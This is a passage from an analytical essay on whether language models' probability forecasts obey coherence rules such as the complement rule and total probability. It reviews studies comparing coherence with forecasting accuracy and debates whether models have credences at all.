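When a formula added more probabilities than it subtracted, the language models' totals were usually above zero, as people's are. The Bayesian sampler model would explain this, because it pulls estimates towards one half and each extra added term adds more of that pull to the total. The larger models in each family came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

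*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such checks, including the law of total probability. By its standard, a forecaster that gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite would narrowly fail the complement check. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the total-probability check 47% of the time and the simpler complement check 58% of the time.

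The best models tested in 2026 do much better on similar rules. On Potash's items, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within two percentage points of the law of total probability on average, though those items supplied all the evidence, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked about real future events. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a comparison with people in which GPT-5 obeyed the complement rule almost perfectly. Li and colleagues found larger errors in Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model released in August 2026, which they tested with its reasoning mode turned off. The sum of the probabilities it wrote for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.12.

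### Whether accuracy and coherence rise together

AI forecasts have also become more accurate. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, from October 2026, AI systems took the top two places in that year's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, reported in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but in spring 2025 it was 20 points.

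These contests score each forecast against what happened, not against the forecaster's other answers, so they don't measure how coherent the winners are. They do show that some AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. Bostrom's standard requires greatly exceeding them, so current systems may still fall short of it in forecasting, however coherent they are.

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have learned about the test period in training, which could have raised their accuracy scores. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation as high as 0.92 between accuracy and obeying the rule for conditional probabilities. For the complement rule, though, the relationship was positive on one set of questions and negative on another.

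General ability could explain much of the link between coherence and accuracy, since a better model should be better at both. Paleka and colleagues tested whether coherence itself improves accuracy by building a program that gave a model several related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the conflicts. The forecasts became more consistent with the rules the program used, but did not reliably become more consistent with other rules or more accurate.

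The minister's forecaster could get a better score whatever happened by removing the conflict, but the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. For the forecaster that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, changing these to 45% and 55% lowers the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. That is an improvement of 0.0025 for each of the two questions. The adjustment adds no information about the event, so a poorly informed forecaster will still forecast poorly.

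The same arithmetic helps explain why coherence varied about a hundredfold among Andrews and Sarkar's models while their average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Share prices are also very hard to predict, so even a good forecaster can score only slightly better than others. A bot could therefore tie with professionals even if its forecasts disagreed with one another by a few percentage points, though a disagreement of twenty points would be much harder to overcome.

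### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

Calling an agent's credences incoherent makes sense only if it has credences. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being *arational*. Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

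Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational too. A false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. A text predictor's internal states only need to help it predict the next word, so they are not defective if they misrepresent the world. People contradict themselves and one another, so the text the model learns from is incoherent, and a model that reproduces this incoherence faithfully has succeeded at its task.

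Developers usually then train such models on human ratings of their answers. Hofweber and colleagues think that if the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states can acquire truth as a standard and so become beliefs. Coherence norms then apply, because for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens, as with the forecaster who moved to 45% and 55%. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they *think* is true, which may not tie the model's states closely enough to the truth.

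Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving offspring, yet people form accurate beliefs in many areas because doing so is useful. A text predictor might do the same. This doesn't quite refute Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a predictor may represent the world accurately and deny only that a false representation would be a defect in it. But if a false belief is a defect in a person, even though evolution selected for something other than truth, it isn't obvious why training on text should rule out the same kind of defect in a predictor.

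The dispute matters less for the commercial models in the 2026 tests, whose training involved much more than text prediction. It also matters little to someone who uses their forecasts, because conflicting probabilities can lead to a bad decision whether the model is irrational or arational. It does affect how to explain an incoherent answer, which might be a failure to reason properly or a leftover of successful training on incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that the two are hard to tell apart in models trained on the internet.

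They also argued in 2024 that norms for *changing* beliefs, such as Bayes' rule, didn't yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for one. That argument is harder to maintain when a model answers questions about inspection logs and track records in its prompt, because these seem to be evidence in the ordinary sense, and a model can respond to them well or badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models answering without step-by-step reasoning did not update accurately.

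### Whether a stated probability is a belief

Even if models have beliefs, the probabilities they state may not reflect them. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the usual ways of eliciting people's credences, such as paying them for accurate forecasts, don't carry over to models, because a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Andrews and Sarkar use hypothetical bets and say that coherence, as they define it, is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match its beliefs.

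Hofweber and colleagues propose calculating a model's credences from the probabilities it assigns to its next words. After a question such as "Is it raining?", they divide the probability of assent by the total probability of assent or dissent. If "yes" and its equivalents have a probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents 0.2, and evasive answers the rest, the credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

Li and colleagues tested a simple version of the method, counting only "yes" and "no", on Qwen3.8-27B. The sum of the credences for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.293, compared with 0.122 for the probabilities the same model wrote out. In 196 of 480 cases, the model leaned towards "no" for both. Hofweber and colleagues could accept these as the model's credences and call it irrational, since they treat the complement rule as a norm rather than part of the definition of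 credence. But a general tendency to answer "no" could produce the same result without revealing anything about what the model takes to be true.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for a model's beliefs in the pattern of its answers instead of in any single answer. They asked nine models about matters such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, using 16 kinds of question for each case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

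This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weak ones. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of inferring the belief from all the other answers. Smolin and Wilder also described the same choice in three ways. A model could be told to act if the probability exceeded a third, told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. Someone maximising the expected result should make the same choice each time. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to doing so, while weaker models often required more confidence before they would bet.

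So a strong model's stated probability seems to be a good guide to how it will act, which is much of what people want from a report of belief. This doesn't show that the model's beliefs are coherent, because all 16 questions were about the same event. A model could act consistently on a credence of 0.2 in A and also on a credence of 0.3 in "A and B". *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes more generally that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent as probabilities.

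It is also unclear whose beliefs these are. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If each conversation is a separate believer, two conversations that give conflicting probabilities are like two people who disagree, and neither has to be incoherent.

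That defence has some force when a model reasons its way to different conclusions on different occasions, but much less when it gives the same conflicting answers each time, as GPT-OSS-120B nearly always did. In new conversations, that model would probably give the same probability whenever it was asked about a small fall, and the same conflicting probability whenever it was asked about a small fall or rise. It is more natural to attribute such a predictable conflict to the model than to disagreement among its conversations.
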